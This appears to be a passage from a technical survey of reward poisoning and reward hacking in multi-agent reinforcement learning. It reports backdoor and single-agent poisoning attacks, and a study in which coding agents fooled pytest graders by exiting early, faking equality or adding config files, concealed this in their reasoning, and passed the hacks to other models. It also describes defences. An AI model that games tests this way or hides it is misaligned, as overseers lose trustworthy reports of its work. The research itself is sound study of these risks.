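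In another summary of their work, about a fleet of taxis, Choi and colleagues claim, without giving figures, that larger teams are easier to attack because each altered reward spreads through more updates. Their claim is about attacks that degrade a team's performance, so it could be true even if larger teams are harder to steer towards an exact joint policy.

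## How one corrupted agent affects its team

An attacker who can't alter the whole team's reward may still be able to alter one agent's copy of it. The other agents learn from accurate rewards, but the corrupted agent can change what they experience and how they act.

### From one reward to the whole team

Suppose an attacker changes only robot 2's copy of the reward for a joint lift, from 10 to −6. As in the offline attack, this makes waiting a dominant strategy for robot 2, so it lifts less and less. Once robot 2 lifts less than 7/22 of the time, robot 1 also does better by waiting, and it learns this from its own unaltered rewards.

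In this case, learning limits the damage. Once robot 2 always waits, the team earns 2 if robot 1 adapts and −5 if it keeps lifting.

The false reward can also reach robot 1 through a shared value estimate. In centralised training, both robots may learn from the same critic, the network that predicts the team's reward. If the critic is trained on both copies of the reward for each joint lift, 10 and −6, it learns their average, 2. Lifting then looks worthwhile to robot 1 only if its partner lifts more than 50% of the time, rather than 32%. This happens even before robot 2 changes its behaviour. Separate critics would prevent this, but robot 1 would still have to respond to a partner that waits. If the robots share one policy network, every update from robot 2's false rewards changes robot 1's policy too.

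### Attacks that corrupt one team member

MARNet, the hidden-trigger attack mentioned at the start, changes the team reward and corrupts every agent. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) argues that this is resource-intensive and easier to notice than corrupting a single agent. One4All (2023) requires corrupting only one agent. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes One4All as a pair of attacks that poison a team by manipulating one agent's observations or its reward function.

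Yu and colleagues also corrupt one agent. The attacker is either a user who supplies a retrained agent to a system where each user supplies one, or someone who works for a company that trains agents for customers. Both can change some of the training observations and rewards, but not the structure of the agent's network.

The attack was tested in SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark, on a map with eight Marines on each side. One agent from a fully trained team was retrained while the other seven were kept fixed. The agent normally learned from the true team reward, but for 20 steps after the trigger appeared, it learned from a reversed version, which penalized it for whatever helped the team. It also earned a reward for changing what its teammates did next.

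The table compares different mixtures of these two rewards. The win rates under attack come from applying the reported relative losses to the original win rates:

| What the corrupted agent learned from after the trigger | Team trained with value decomposition | Team trained with QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Influence on teammates only | 83% | 86% |
| Reversed team reward only | 20% | 30% |
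| Equal mixture of both | 8% | 9% |

When the trigger didn't appear, the teams with the mixed reward still won about 92% and 93% of their battles, so a designer who tested them only without the trigger would see little wrong.

The other seven agents couldn't learn during the attack, so the corrupted agent could affect them only by changing what they saw. In a recorded battle, it moved away from the fighting but stayed in view. Some teammates followed it into bad positions or stopped shooting to move. The team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time, and all eight units died. Guo and colleagues saw something similar when they trained one team member to lose. It hid behind the others and disrupted their decisions, then walked forward to be killed once they were dead.

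Part of the loss may come from having one fewer unit in the fight. Yu and colleagues don't compare their corrupted agent with one that just stops shooting, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss this explains. The influence reward on its own did little damage, probably because a teammate can change its action without doing any worse.

Other attacks try to choose more carefully how the teammates' behaviour changes. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) trains a hostile agent alongside a second program that looks for damaging actions for each teammate. The hostile agent learns to steer the teammates towards those actions. The paper reports successful attacks in StarCraft II, simulated robot control and a real robot swarm. *BLAST* rewards the corrupted agent for bringing its teammates into situations that resemble recorded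 failures.

### One participant in federated learning

In federated reinforcement learning, participants train on their own data and send a server their changes to a shared model, but not the data. The server combines the changes and sends back the new model. The participants may never act in the same environment, so a false reward spreads through the model rather than through their behaviour.

Suppose ten participants each propose a change to one number in the model, and the server takes the average. Nine propose +1. If the tenth learns from reversed rewards and proposes −1, the average falls only to +0.8. But in a simple method whose updates are proportional to the reward, the attacker could also multiply its rewards by ten and propose −10, which would bring the average to −0.1. All ten participants would then start the next round from a model that had moved in the wrong direction.

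Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of poisoned rewards as an optimisation problem. Their attack covers methods that adjust the policy directly, including those with a critic. Against methods with a critic, the attacker trains a private critic and a public one to make the poisoning more effective. They prove that the attack can make the shared objective strictly worse, which guarantees some harm but not a large amount. In simulated control tasks of varying difficulty, the attack consistently lowered performance and did more damage than the attacks they compared it with. They also tested it against federated methods designed to be robust. The server can replace the plain average with a rule that limits any one participant's influence, as described in "Learning methods that tolerate corrupted rewards".

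### Coding agents that learned to fool their tests

A teammate can become corrupted without an attacker. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with a weak grader until the agents learned to pass tests without solving the tasks, then showed those agents' work to other agents.

The grader ran each submission with pytest, a common testing program for Python. The submitted code could interfere with the tests in three known ways. It could stop pytest early while reporting success, return an object that compared as equal to any expected answer, or add a configuration file that changed failures into passes.

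A pass from this grader could therefore mean either a correct program or a hack. Hu and colleagues built a second, stricter grader that ran the solution without pytest and compared its answers with the expected ones as text. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it met three conditions:

- A detector found one of the three exploits in the code.
- The submission passed the weak grader.
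- It failed the strict grader.

Neither the detector nor a disagreement between the graders is enough on its own to confirm a hack. The detector might flag an exploit that never runs or a program that is correct anyway, and the strict grader might reject a program for an unrelated reason. Hu and colleagues checked 400 confirmed hacks by hand and found that all were real, but this doesn't show how many hacks the criterion missed. For example, some agents stored the answers to the test cases in their code, and these programs could pass even the strict grader because it used the same test cases.

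The training used four small open-weight models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and 1,461 difficult programming-contest problems. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the exploits. Telling the agents not to use them delayed and reduced hacking but didn't stop it.

In the other version, the instructions didn't mention hacking. The models had learned about the exploits from nearly 47,000 artificial documents, which described the exploits as misaligned behaviour. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, all four models had learned to hack. Their written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks in two models and nearly all of them in the other two.

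Hu and colleagues designed this training to produce hacking agents, so it gives little idea of how often such agents arise in practice. They used two of these agents as sources for the next experiments. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mainly used the configuration file, while the other, based on Gemma 3 12B, mainly stopped the tests early.

### How often other agents copied the hacks

Each clean agent saw three, five or ten of a source's submissions before solving a new problem. The examples came from other problems, and the instructions presented them as teammates' solutions that had passed the automated grader. The table shows the percentage of the clean agents' submissions that were confirmed hacks, averaged over three runs:

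| Clean agent | Configuration-file source: 3, 5, 10 examples | Early-exit source: 3, 5, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1, 73.0, 76.5 | 21.4, 28.0, 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8, 72.0, 76.7 | 2.5, 14.3, 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5, 73.6, 84.9 | 18.0, 15.2, 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1, 15.7, 17.4 | 8.0, 9.3, 12.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2, 25.2, 40.9 | 8.8, 12.1, 15.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0, 12.7, 16.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 1.4 |
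| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8, 3.7, 3.8 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.0 |

The other six models, all open-weight, stayed at or below 1.1%. Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate can mean that a model declines to cheat or that it can't recognise and reproduce the exploit. They suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it looks like an ordinary test setup that a team might reuse, while a command to quit has no obvious connection to the problem.

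Source agents that had seen the documents without reinforcement learning, or had reinforcement learning without the documents, caused almost no copying. But a Gemma model that Hu and colleagues told to hack, and to encourage others to hack, spread its exploit about as well as the trained one. So the clean agents seem to have responded to the code in front of them, whether training or instructions had led the source agent to write it.

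GPT-5.5 also produced hacks in another test, where agents whose first attempt failed could read the test output and try again up to eight times. With the configuration-file source, it produced a hack in 14.5% of these cases after seeing three examples and 24.9% after seeing ten, compared with 12.8% and 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test that stops after the first attempt would not detect these hacks.

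The hacks also spread through a shared memory of past submissions and test results. When the source was the configuration file, 28.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions over 12 rounds were hacks, compared with 14.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and none of GPT-5.5's.

Finally, Hu and colleagues had the two sources write plans in plain language for clean agents to turn into code. The configuration-file source recommended its usual exploit in 68.1% of its plans, although it had trained only as a coder. Llama 3.3 70B, which had produced no hacks after seeing that source's code in the first test, hacked 16.0% of the problems when given its plans. When both agents could revise their work over up to 16 attempts, Llama hacked 40.9% of the problems at least once. Claude Opus 4.7, which had readily copied the code, reached only 10.4% under the same conditions. A model that does not adopt a hack in one form may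 therefore adopt it in another. With a clean planner, no coder hacked more than 1% of the problems.

### When hacks grow or die out

Hu and colleagues also built chains of agents to test whether the hacks would last after the source had left. The first clean agent saw the source's passing submissions, the second saw only the first agent's passing submissions, and so on through six agents running the same model.

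Whether a small number of hacks grows depends on how often agents copy them and how often agents pass without them. Let k be the number of examples each agent sees, θ₁ the probability that it hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u₀ the probability that it passes when no example is a hack. If a small share x of the submissions are hacks, an agent sees one in about kx of its attempts and copies it in about kxθ₁ of them. Dividing by u₀ gives the share of hacks among the submissions passed on. Each step therefore multiplies the share by about

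R = kθ₁ / u₀

Hacks grow when R is above 1 and die out when it is below 1.

Suppose each agent sees five examples from a pool in which 1% of submissions are hacks, and copies a lone hack 6% of the time. The agent sees a hack in about 5% of its attempts, so about 0.3% of its attempts are hacks. On easy problems, which it passes 60% of the time, hacks make up about 0.5% of its passing submissions, half their share of the original pool. On hard problems, which it passes only 10% of the time, they make up about 3%, three times their original share. The agent hacks at the same rate on both, but hacks are a larger share of its passing submissions on hard problems because it has fewer legitimate passes.

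The formula describes averages, so chance can change the outcome when hacks are rare. If the next agent makes 100 attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of a hack, there is a 74% chance that it produces none and the chain of copying ends. The formula also assumes that agents see a random selection of examples, respond the same way at each step and never hack unless they have seen a hack. It applies only while hacks are rare, so a larger share of hacks can grow even when R is below 1.

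In the experiments, hacks usually became rarer along the chain when agents worked on the full set of problems. They lasted longer on hard problems, which Hu and colleagues defined as problems that a clean copy of the model solved in at most half of its attempts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, they estimated R at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked examples contained comments justifying the exploit. Without such comments, the estimate was below 1. The early-exit hack spread along these chains, rising sharply between the second and third agents.

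The justifications also became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next, according to a Claude model that rated them. Later agents placed the exit command inside otherwise normal code. These changes made the hack spread much more easily. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw ten examples from the last agent in a chain, 83.2% of its submissions were hacks, compared with 14.7% when it saw examples from the original source. For Qwen3-235B, the rate rose from 15.6% to 87.1%.

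Hu and colleagues then tested the dilution effect by adding to the pool submissions that had passed the strict grader. Their formula predicted that hacks would stop growing once these submissions made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacks grew when the researchers added none, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, hacks disappeared from all three chains by the third step. This is better evidence for the formula than the comparison between easy and hard problems, because the researchers directly changed the supply of legitimate solutions.

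### Choosing coders and solutions

A hacking agent can also affect a team whose other members never copy it. In one experiment, a lead agent assigned each problem to either a hacking agent or one of three clean agents. It could see each coder's previous code, pass rate under the weak grader, and cost. Several models in the lead role chose the hacking agent more often than they chose a clean version of the same small model, and some still did so when they had no information about cost or size.

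The lead agents had instructions to get problems solved correctly, and they could read the corrupted agent's code. But the weak grader gave that agent a better record than it deserved. If the team shares its submissions, giving that agent more work also exposes the other agents to more hacked code.

In another experiment, all four coders attempted the same problem, and a clean agent used their code and test results to write the final solution. Hu and colleagues looked only at problems where the source had passed the weak grader. When none of the three clean coders had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in 23.1% of cases with the configuration-file source and 42.7% with the early-exit source. The rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 34.5% and 12.8%, respectively. When at least one clean coder had passed, the rate was below 1% for every model. As in the chains, hacks succeeded most often when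 little legitimate work was available.

### What code review caught

The simplest defence was to ask the coder to check whether its program really solved the problem and rewrite it if not. The instruction didn't name any exploit. This reduced hacking in every model tested, but most models still produced some hacks.

A separate reviewer worked better, blocking most hacks when it decided whether to accept each finished program. But most models accepted more hacks as reviewers when told that the program had passed all its tests, so the weak grader's mistakes could influence the reviewer too.

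Hu and colleagues also let reviewers send rejected programs back for revision, up to four times. Every reviewer reduced the number of hacks the team delivered, and several brought it to or near zero. But these strict reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, which the experimenters had checked by hand. A low hack rate alone therefore doesn't show that review works, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have a hack rate of zero.

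In a chain of agents, a reviewer's effect on the growth of hacks depends on how much more often it accepts legitimate passes than hacks. Review multiplies R by the acceptance rate for hacks divided by the acceptance rate for legitimate passes. If R is 3 and the reviewer accepts 90% of legitimate passes, it must accept fewer than 30% of hacks to stop them from growing. A reviewer can miss some hacks and still stop their growth, provided it doesn't reject too much legitimate work.

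Hu and colleagues tested review only against hacks that began in a planner's instructions, and all the experiments used Python problems and the same known exploits. They recommend treating teammates' code, plans and memories as untrusted, and checking the final program with a grader without the training grader's weaknesses.

### Copying without a shared reward

The clean agents in these experiments never trained with the sources. They copied hacks from text they had just read, without any change to their models. Some may have treated the configuration file as part of the team's usual setup rather than as a way to get a higher score.

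Joint training on a team reward could make the copying permanent. If the only attempt that passed a hard problem contained a copied hack, GRPO would reinforce both the agent that supplied the hack and the one that copied it. Avalon-M1 reports exploits found during this kind of joint training but doesn't trace whether one agent learned them from another. Hu and colleagues traced the copying but didn't train the agents together, so neither experiment measures how much a shared reward would speed up the spread.

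## Learning methods that tolerate corrupted rewards

A learner with a poisoned dataset often has nothing to check it against. Suppose the dataset gives a reward of −6 when agents lift a crate together. An attacker may have lowered the reward from 10, or lifting may really damage the crate. The data look the same either way, so no learner can always make the best choice. A defence can therefore guarantee a limit on lost performance if the corruption stays within a stated limit, but it can't guarantee that the learner will recover the true rewards.

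### Assuming that the attacker did no more than necessary

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic study a single agent that knows how its actions change the state but sees only poisoned rewards. They assume that the attacker made the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that puts its target policy π† ahead of every other deterministic policy by a margin ε. The agent considers every true reward function R that such an attack would have turned into the rewards R̂ it sees, and solves

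max over π of min over R of ρ(π, R), subject to R̂ = Attack(R, π†, ε)

Here ρ is the policy's score, its expected discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case score.

The crate game fits this setting if one controller chooses for both robots. With "both wait" as the attacker's target and a margin of 1, the smallest change that works lowers the reward for lifting together from 10 to 5.5 and raises the reward for both waiting from 2 to 6.5. The controller sees that these two rewards differ by exactly the margin. The two rewards of −5 are below the target's reward by much more than the margin, so the attacker had no reason to change them. The true rewards must therefore be 5.5 + α for lifting together and 6.5 − α for both waiting, where α is zero or more.

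Always waiting is risky because α could be large. If the controller lifts half the time and waits the other half, α cancels and the controller earns 6 on average. No other policy has a better worst case. The controller would earn 2 without the defence and could earn 10 if it knew the true rewards.

In longer tasks, the agent looks for every single-action change to the target policy that lowers the poisoned score by exactly ε. For each one, it adds the constraint

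⟨ψ′ − ψ†, ψ⟩ ≥ 0

where ψ, ψ† and ψ′ list how often the agent's policy, the target policy and the changed target policy take each action in each state. In the crate game, this means lifting together at least as often as both waiting. The agent then maximises its poisoned score under these constraints, which is a linear program. Banihashem and colleagues prove that its true score will be at least as high as the poisoned score it calculates.

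They also bound the shortfall from the best true score. Let L be the shortfall without a defence and g the poisoned score that the defence gives up. If actions don't affect later states, the defended shortfall is at most the larger of g and

(L + ε)/2 + g − ε

For the controller, L is 8, g is 0.5 and ε is 1, so the bound is 4, exactly the difference between 10 and 6.

In a four-state simulation, the defended policy had a true score of 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the best policy and −0.42 for the attacker's. (The paper's caption gives −0.42 as the target's poisoned score, but this looks like a mix-up, since the target policy is the best one under the poisoned rewards.)

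The defence depends on a good estimate of the attacker's margin, ε. If the agent's upper limit for ε is too low, it treats the poisoned rewards as genuine and adopts the target policy. An attacker who expects a limit of 2 can use a margin of 3, which increases the distance between the true and poisoned rewards from about 6.4 to 7.8. If the limit is too high, the agent may treat genuine rewards as poisoned. A controller whose true rewards were 5.5 and 6.5 would then earn 6 instead of 6.5.

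The defence can also lower the agent's true reward if an attacker changes the rewards more than necessary. Suppose the attacker raises the reward for robot 1 lifting alone from −5 to 6, which is closer to the target's 6.5 than the 5.5 for lifting together. A controller with a high limit for ε would mistake this gap of 0.5 for the margin and split its time between waiting and lifting with robot 1 alone. Its true average reward would be −1.5, less than the 2 it would get without the defence. Random noise added after the attack also interferes with the defence because it hides the exact gaps. In the experiments, a looser test for matching gaps helped with noisy rewards but could lower performance when there was no noise.

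### Why the same reasoning may not help a team

The guarantee covers one agent. The earlier attack on robots that learn separately made waiting a dominant strategy by lowering the shared reward for lifting together to −6, exactly one margin below the −5 for one robot lifting. If the robots know that the attacker kept the total change as small as possible, they can infer from this gap that the reward for lifting together may once have been higher, or one of the −5s lower. They can't infer whether anyone changed the rewards, or by how much.

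This attacker had no reason to change the reward of 2 for both waiting, because it is already well above the −5 it has to exceed. Waiting therefore guarantees the robots 2, while lifting together guarantees only −6. Robots that maximise their worst-case reward keep waiting, as the attacker wants. The controller did better because the attack it faced had raised the target's own reward, so the controller could treat that reward as suspect.

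### Tasks that resist cheap attacks

Some tasks resist reward attacks even when the learner has no special defence. The 2026 test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, described earlier, determines whether an attacker can make the target policy beat every alternative by a positive margin without changing the target policy's own rewards. It applies to linear decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action. The attacker's new reward weights must stay within a fixed size limit, and the target policy has to beat the alternatives only in the states it visits. Finding the largest margin is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve when there are finitely many states and actions.

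The margin can be zero, as in the case of a robot with three speeds. If the learner assumes that reward changes linearly with speed, its estimate for medium is always halfway between its estimates for slow and fast. An attacker therefore can't make medium look better than both. Lowering the reward for fast also lowers the learner's estimate for medium or raises its estimate for slow. The attacker could easily make the robot prefer fast, so resistance depends on which action the attacker targets as well as on the task.

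The proof of resistance uses one standard learning method, LSVI-UCB, to show that an attack that makes only small total changes to the rewards can't work on every competent learner. Some other learner might still be vulnerable. An attacker who doesn't know the task can also succeed under extra conditions. The total change it makes to the rewards grows roughly as T^0.75 over T episodes, so 10,000 times as many episodes require about 1,000 times as much change.

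In the control experiments described earlier, the attacker's goals included making a simulated robot run backwards and holding a pendulum sideways. The attacker's changes to the rewards tapered off in every case that the test classed as vulnerable, but did not taper off in 92–95% of the cases classed as resistant. The paper has no team version of the theorem, and the proof assumes a fixed environment, whereas an agent's environment changes as its teammates learn.

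### Learning from partly corrupted team data

Corruption-robust offline methods assume a limit on how many records the attacker changed, but not on how it changed them. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, let the attacker inspect the dataset and replace a fraction ε of it. Their method uses estimators that limit the effect of outliers, and it lowers the estimated value of choices with little data.

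These methods need enough records of the relevant choices, known as good coverage. If 1,000 records include only ten joint lifts, an attacker who can change 1% of the dataset can rewrite all ten, and no estimator can recover the true reward from them. Under uniform coverage, where the data cover every direction in the feature space, the loss due to corruption grows in proportion to ε, the corrupted share of the data. Under weaker coverage, the general bound grows with √ε, so reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% halves the bound instead of cutting it by three quarters.

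Nika and colleagues also prove that no method can eliminate this loss. For any method, there is a game and a corrupted dataset for which the loss is at least proportional to ε with a probability of at least 1/4. On clean data, one of their methods matches the best earlier guarantee. Without uniform coverage, the learner must know an upper limit on ε, because any method that does well on clean data without knowing one can fail badly on some corrupted dataset. These results apply to games between two opponents, not teammates.

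In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to any number of agents, including teams. Their data contain pairs of recorded episodes, with a label for each agent that marks one episode as better. The episode with the higher total reward is more likely to be marked as better when the difference in reward is larger. For example, a difference of 2 gives it about an 88% chance. The attacker can change both the episodes and the labels in a fraction ε of the records.

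The learner first estimates each agent's reward with a method that limits the influence of suspicious labels. It then calculates high and low estimates of what the agents could earn, and chooses the joint policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap. The Nash gap is the sum of what each agent could gain by switching alone. The main terms for n agents are:

| What the clean data cover | What the learner seeks | Loss due to corruption | Efficient algorithm? |
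|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in the feature space | Nash equilibrium | Almost proportional to nε | No |
| A Nash equilibrium and each agent's departures from it | Nash equilibrium | Proportional to n√ε | No |
| A Nash equilibrium and each agent's departures from it | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Proportional to n√ε | Nearly |

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents can coordinate their random choices, and none would gain by committing in advance to a different policy. The algorithm for finding one takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Its √ε rate matches the rate of a single-agent method published by Mandal and colleagues in 2025, so the single-agent guarantee has a multi-agent version.

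The weaker coverage requirement helps large teams. If 20 agents each have two actions and the equilibrium uses fixed actions, a one-step dataset needs only 21 joint actions, the equilibrium and the 20 in which a single agent departs from it. Full coverage would need more than a million.

But a team with a small Nash gap can still perform badly. "Both wait" has a Nash gap of zero, although the robots earn 2 instead of 10. Data about that equilibrium and departures from it by one robot at a time need not include any joint lifts. The learner could therefore meet the guarantee perfectly without finding out that lifting together pays more, and an attacker who wants the robots to wait would get that result.

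With clean data and ε set to zero, the guaranteed gap shrinks as the dataset grows. If the designer allows for 5% corruption but the data is clean, the guarantee still includes the loss for 5%. The full bound for uniform coverage also has a term that grows exponentially with episode length, because the size of a large difference in reward is hard to infer from labels. At ten steps, that factor is about 22,000, so the bound can exceed the largest possible gap. Nika and colleagues leave experiments with these methods to future work.

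### Planning for each agent's worst case

A designer can also give each agent a set of possible reward functions instead of a single estimate. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, study robust Nash equilibria, in which no agent can improve its own worst-case total reward by changing its policy alone. They prove that such an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions.

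This protection can make the robots perform worse when nobody has changed the rewards. Suppose the designer trusts the other entries in the crate table but thinks the reward for a joint lift could be up to 9 points too high. The robots then plan for a reward of 1 instead of 10, so robots that start out equally likely to lift or wait learn to wait, as they would if an attacker had cut the reward to 1. If every entry could be wrong by the same amount, independently of the others, the robots would subtract that amount from the whole table, which would not change what they learn.

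The agents can also assume different worst cases, which turns a shared reward into conflicting ones even without tampering. If only robot 1 allows for a joint-lift reward of −6, both robots learn to wait, just as they do when an attacker poisons one robot's copy of the reward.

McMahan and colleagues show that finding a robust equilibrium is equivalent to finding an ordinary one after subtracting a suitable penalty from each agent's reward. If errors in the reward table total at most u, the worst case puts all the error on the most likely joint action. The penalty is then u times that action's probability, which encourages the agents to be less predictable. Many learning methods already reward randomness to help agents explore, and common versions of this bonus also make the result robust to a particular set of reward errors.

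Finding a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a one-step game between two opponents with uncertain rewards, so an efficient general solution is unlikely. McMahan and colleagues identify cases that they can solve efficiently, but these also involve two opponents, so the efficiency guarantee doesn't extend to teams.

### Combining updates from several participants

Federated learning offers another defence, because the server can compare updates from different participants. In the earlier example, nine participants proposed +1 and an attacker proposed −10, which lowered the average to −0.1. The median is still +1, and the average is also +1 if the server first discards the highest and lowest proposals. With ten participants, four or fewer attackers can't push the median outside the range of the honest proposals.

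Taking the median also discards honest proposals based on unusual experience. If only one participant's robots have to pass through a narrow gate, that participant may correctly propose +10 while the other nine propose 0. The average is +1, so the shared model learns something about the gate, but the median is 0. Attackers can also keep their proposals within the range of honest proposals and pull the model slightly in the same direction every round.

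Nika and colleagues mention earlier corruption-robust methods for distributed reinforcement learning, but these focus on single-agent decision processes. Participants in a distributed system can train separately, so a guarantee about their shared model doesn't automatically apply to agents that act together.

Robust aggregation also needs participants whose errors are at least partly independent. If one grader broadcasts a false reward to the whole team, the median of the agents' updates reflects the error too. The reward's designer could use several independent graders, which might help.

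## Designing and testing a team reward

A designer can catch many reward faults before or during training. The steps below are in a sensible working order, though the evidence for them varies:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Measure the intended objective separately | Experiments with single language models |
| List the joint behaviours that score well | Reasoning, and cases of teams settling on poor ones |
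| Use potential-based bonuses, or cap and phase out others | Proofs, and some experiments |
| Score trivial teams | Faults found in real graders |
| Protect the grader | A controlled comparison with tool-using agents |
| Reward agents for checking evidence | A training experiment with pairs of agents |
| Limit what one event can pay | Experiments with single language models |
| Remove or replace a team member | Experiments and proofs about measuring reliance |
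| Search for the smallest change that flips the behaviour | Mostly reasoning |

### Measure the objective separately

The designer should state the intended objective without mentioning the reward, for example "the crate is on the shelf", and measure it in a way that never affects training. A person could check photographs of the shelf from a sample of episodes. If the reward rises while the number of crates on the shelf doesn't, something is wrong. Using the photographs to compute the reward would spoil the check, because the robots might learn to fool the camera too.

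*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models on medical questions, with another model grading their answers against a list of criteria. It also tested them on HealthBench, a separate benchmark. With a weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

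A designer can also test the grader before training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested deliberately weakened graders on generated cases with known answers, then trained a model against each one while an exact grader scored every attempt in the background. In every repeated run, training on one overly lenient grader gave a lower true reward than training on the exact grader. Most designers have no exact grader, but they can carefully check a small sample.

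A measurement kept separate from the reward may still miss the same exploits. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, Claude Code three times used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the held-out tests, because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed. More tests of the same kind might not have caught the shortcut either.

### List the joint behaviours that score well

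In a small game, the designer can calculate every equilibrium. In a larger one, it helps to list ways a team could score well by repeating one event, leaving the work to one member or settling into a safe routine. The list should include poor equilibria as well as exploits, because the two need different remedies. In the crate game, "both wait" belongs on the list as a poor equilibrium, even though its reward of 2 is accurate.

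*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that on one Overcooked layout, an existing learning method consistently settled on a joint policy in which only one cook delivered soup. With the same reward, a method that made agents more optimistic about joint actions got the cooks to move in a circle, which sped up deliveries.

*s$^3$* (2026), a method for training teams of language models, counts a team as successful if at least one agent reaches the correct answer. This avoids rewarding agents for solving the problem separately and then arguing towards a consensus. But on a question with four options, four agents could guarantee success by each choosing a different one, so the designer would also need to check which answer the team submits.

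The list will never be complete, so the designer should keep adding to it as the team learns. Zarov and colleagues first found many of Avalon-M1's exploits in training records rather than by reading the environments' code.

### Cap the bonuses and phase them out

Potential-based bonuses are the safest choice because they leave the equilibria unchanged. For other bonuses, a cap can at least protect the best joint policy. Let V(π) be the expected task return of joint policy π, B(π) its expected total bonus, π* the best joint policy for the task, and g the gap between the best and second-best task returns. For any other joint policy π,

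[V(π*) + B(π*)] − [V(π) + B(π)] ≥ g − [B(π) − B(π*)]

If the total bonuses of any two joint policies differ by less than g, the right side is positive and the best joint policy stays the best. The comparison only needs to cover policies that choose fixed actions, because a random mixture of these policies can't earn more than the best one in it.

In the crate game, the gap is 10 − 2 = 8, and a bonus of c for each waiting robot adds between 0 and 2c. The cap therefore requires 2c < 8, or c < 4, which matches the limit found earlier.

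The cap doesn't guarantee that the robots will learn the best joint policy, because even a bonus below the cap raises the tipping point. If they start by lifting 35% of the time, the largest safe bonus is just under 0.7, far below the cap. The cap also applies to the total bonus over an episode, so a bonus of 0.01 per step is too large if a team can collect it 1,000 times.

In a large task, the second-best joint policy may be almost as good as the best, leaving hardly any room for bonuses. A looser rule is to make every success worth more than every failure, as *s$^3$* does with the reward

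R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the text allowance used)

Here S is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Successful teams receive between 0.75 and 1, and failed teams receive 0 however little they write. Penalizing failed teams for writing more would reward them for giving up early.

This looser rule compares single results, not averages. A team that succeeds 80% of the time and always uses its full allowance averages 0.6. A team that succeeds 65% of the time and uses a tenth of its allowance averages about 0.63, so training could favour the less reliable team. Reducing the 0.25 to 0.05 would give the more reliable team the higher average.

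Phasing out bonuses limits the harm from a cap that was too generous. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) multiplies its Overcooked bonuses at step t by

α(t) = max(0, 1 − t/H)

It sets H to 60 million steps, the length of the whole training run, so the weight reaches zero only at the end. A smaller H would leave time to train on deliveries alone.

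Suppose the crate robots start with a waiting bonus of 5. The bonus falls below the cap of 4 a fifth of the way through the phase-out, but by then the robots may have learned to always wait. Removing the bonus doesn't undo that habit, because neither robot gains by lifting alone. Zhang found no method for language-model teams that times the phase-out according to the team's measured progress, so developers have to choose a schedule by hand.

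### Decide how much detail to reward

Detailed rewards teach faster but give agents more to exploit. Ritz and colleagues' factory agents, for example, learned only when rewarded for each processing step. But when *WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025) gave a model that uses websites partial credit for text similar to the correct action, the model repeated the most common action in its prompts and earned an average reward of nearly 0.6. The developers kept the simpler reward for correct actions and formatting.

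In a programming experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models that earned credit for each passed test hacked the reward about as much as models that earned credit only for passing every test, and performed only slightly better at the end. What a reward measures may matter more than how detailed it is, since a passed test is usually real progress, while similar text may be worthless.

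Designers can test whether partial scores predict final success by comparing the two. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) did this for attempts by partly trained web agents and measured how often attempts with high progress scores still failed. Scores based on the website's database predicted success better than scores from a language-model judge, which overestimated progress when a page looked right but hidden fields were wrong. Designers need to repeat the test during training, since agents may later find ways to raise the partial score without improving final success.

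Designers can also give bonuses only for successful attempts. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) does this with a capped bonus for varied answers. But a team that never succeeds then learns nothing from the bonus. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes agents that kept filling in form fields without submitting the form, and warns that rewarding only success can leave agents without guidance early in training. It recommends always rewarding safety and verified progress, and making rewards for extras such as efficiency depend on success once the agents sometimes succeed. This is practitioners' advice, not the result of a controlled comparison.

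### Score teams that can't do the task

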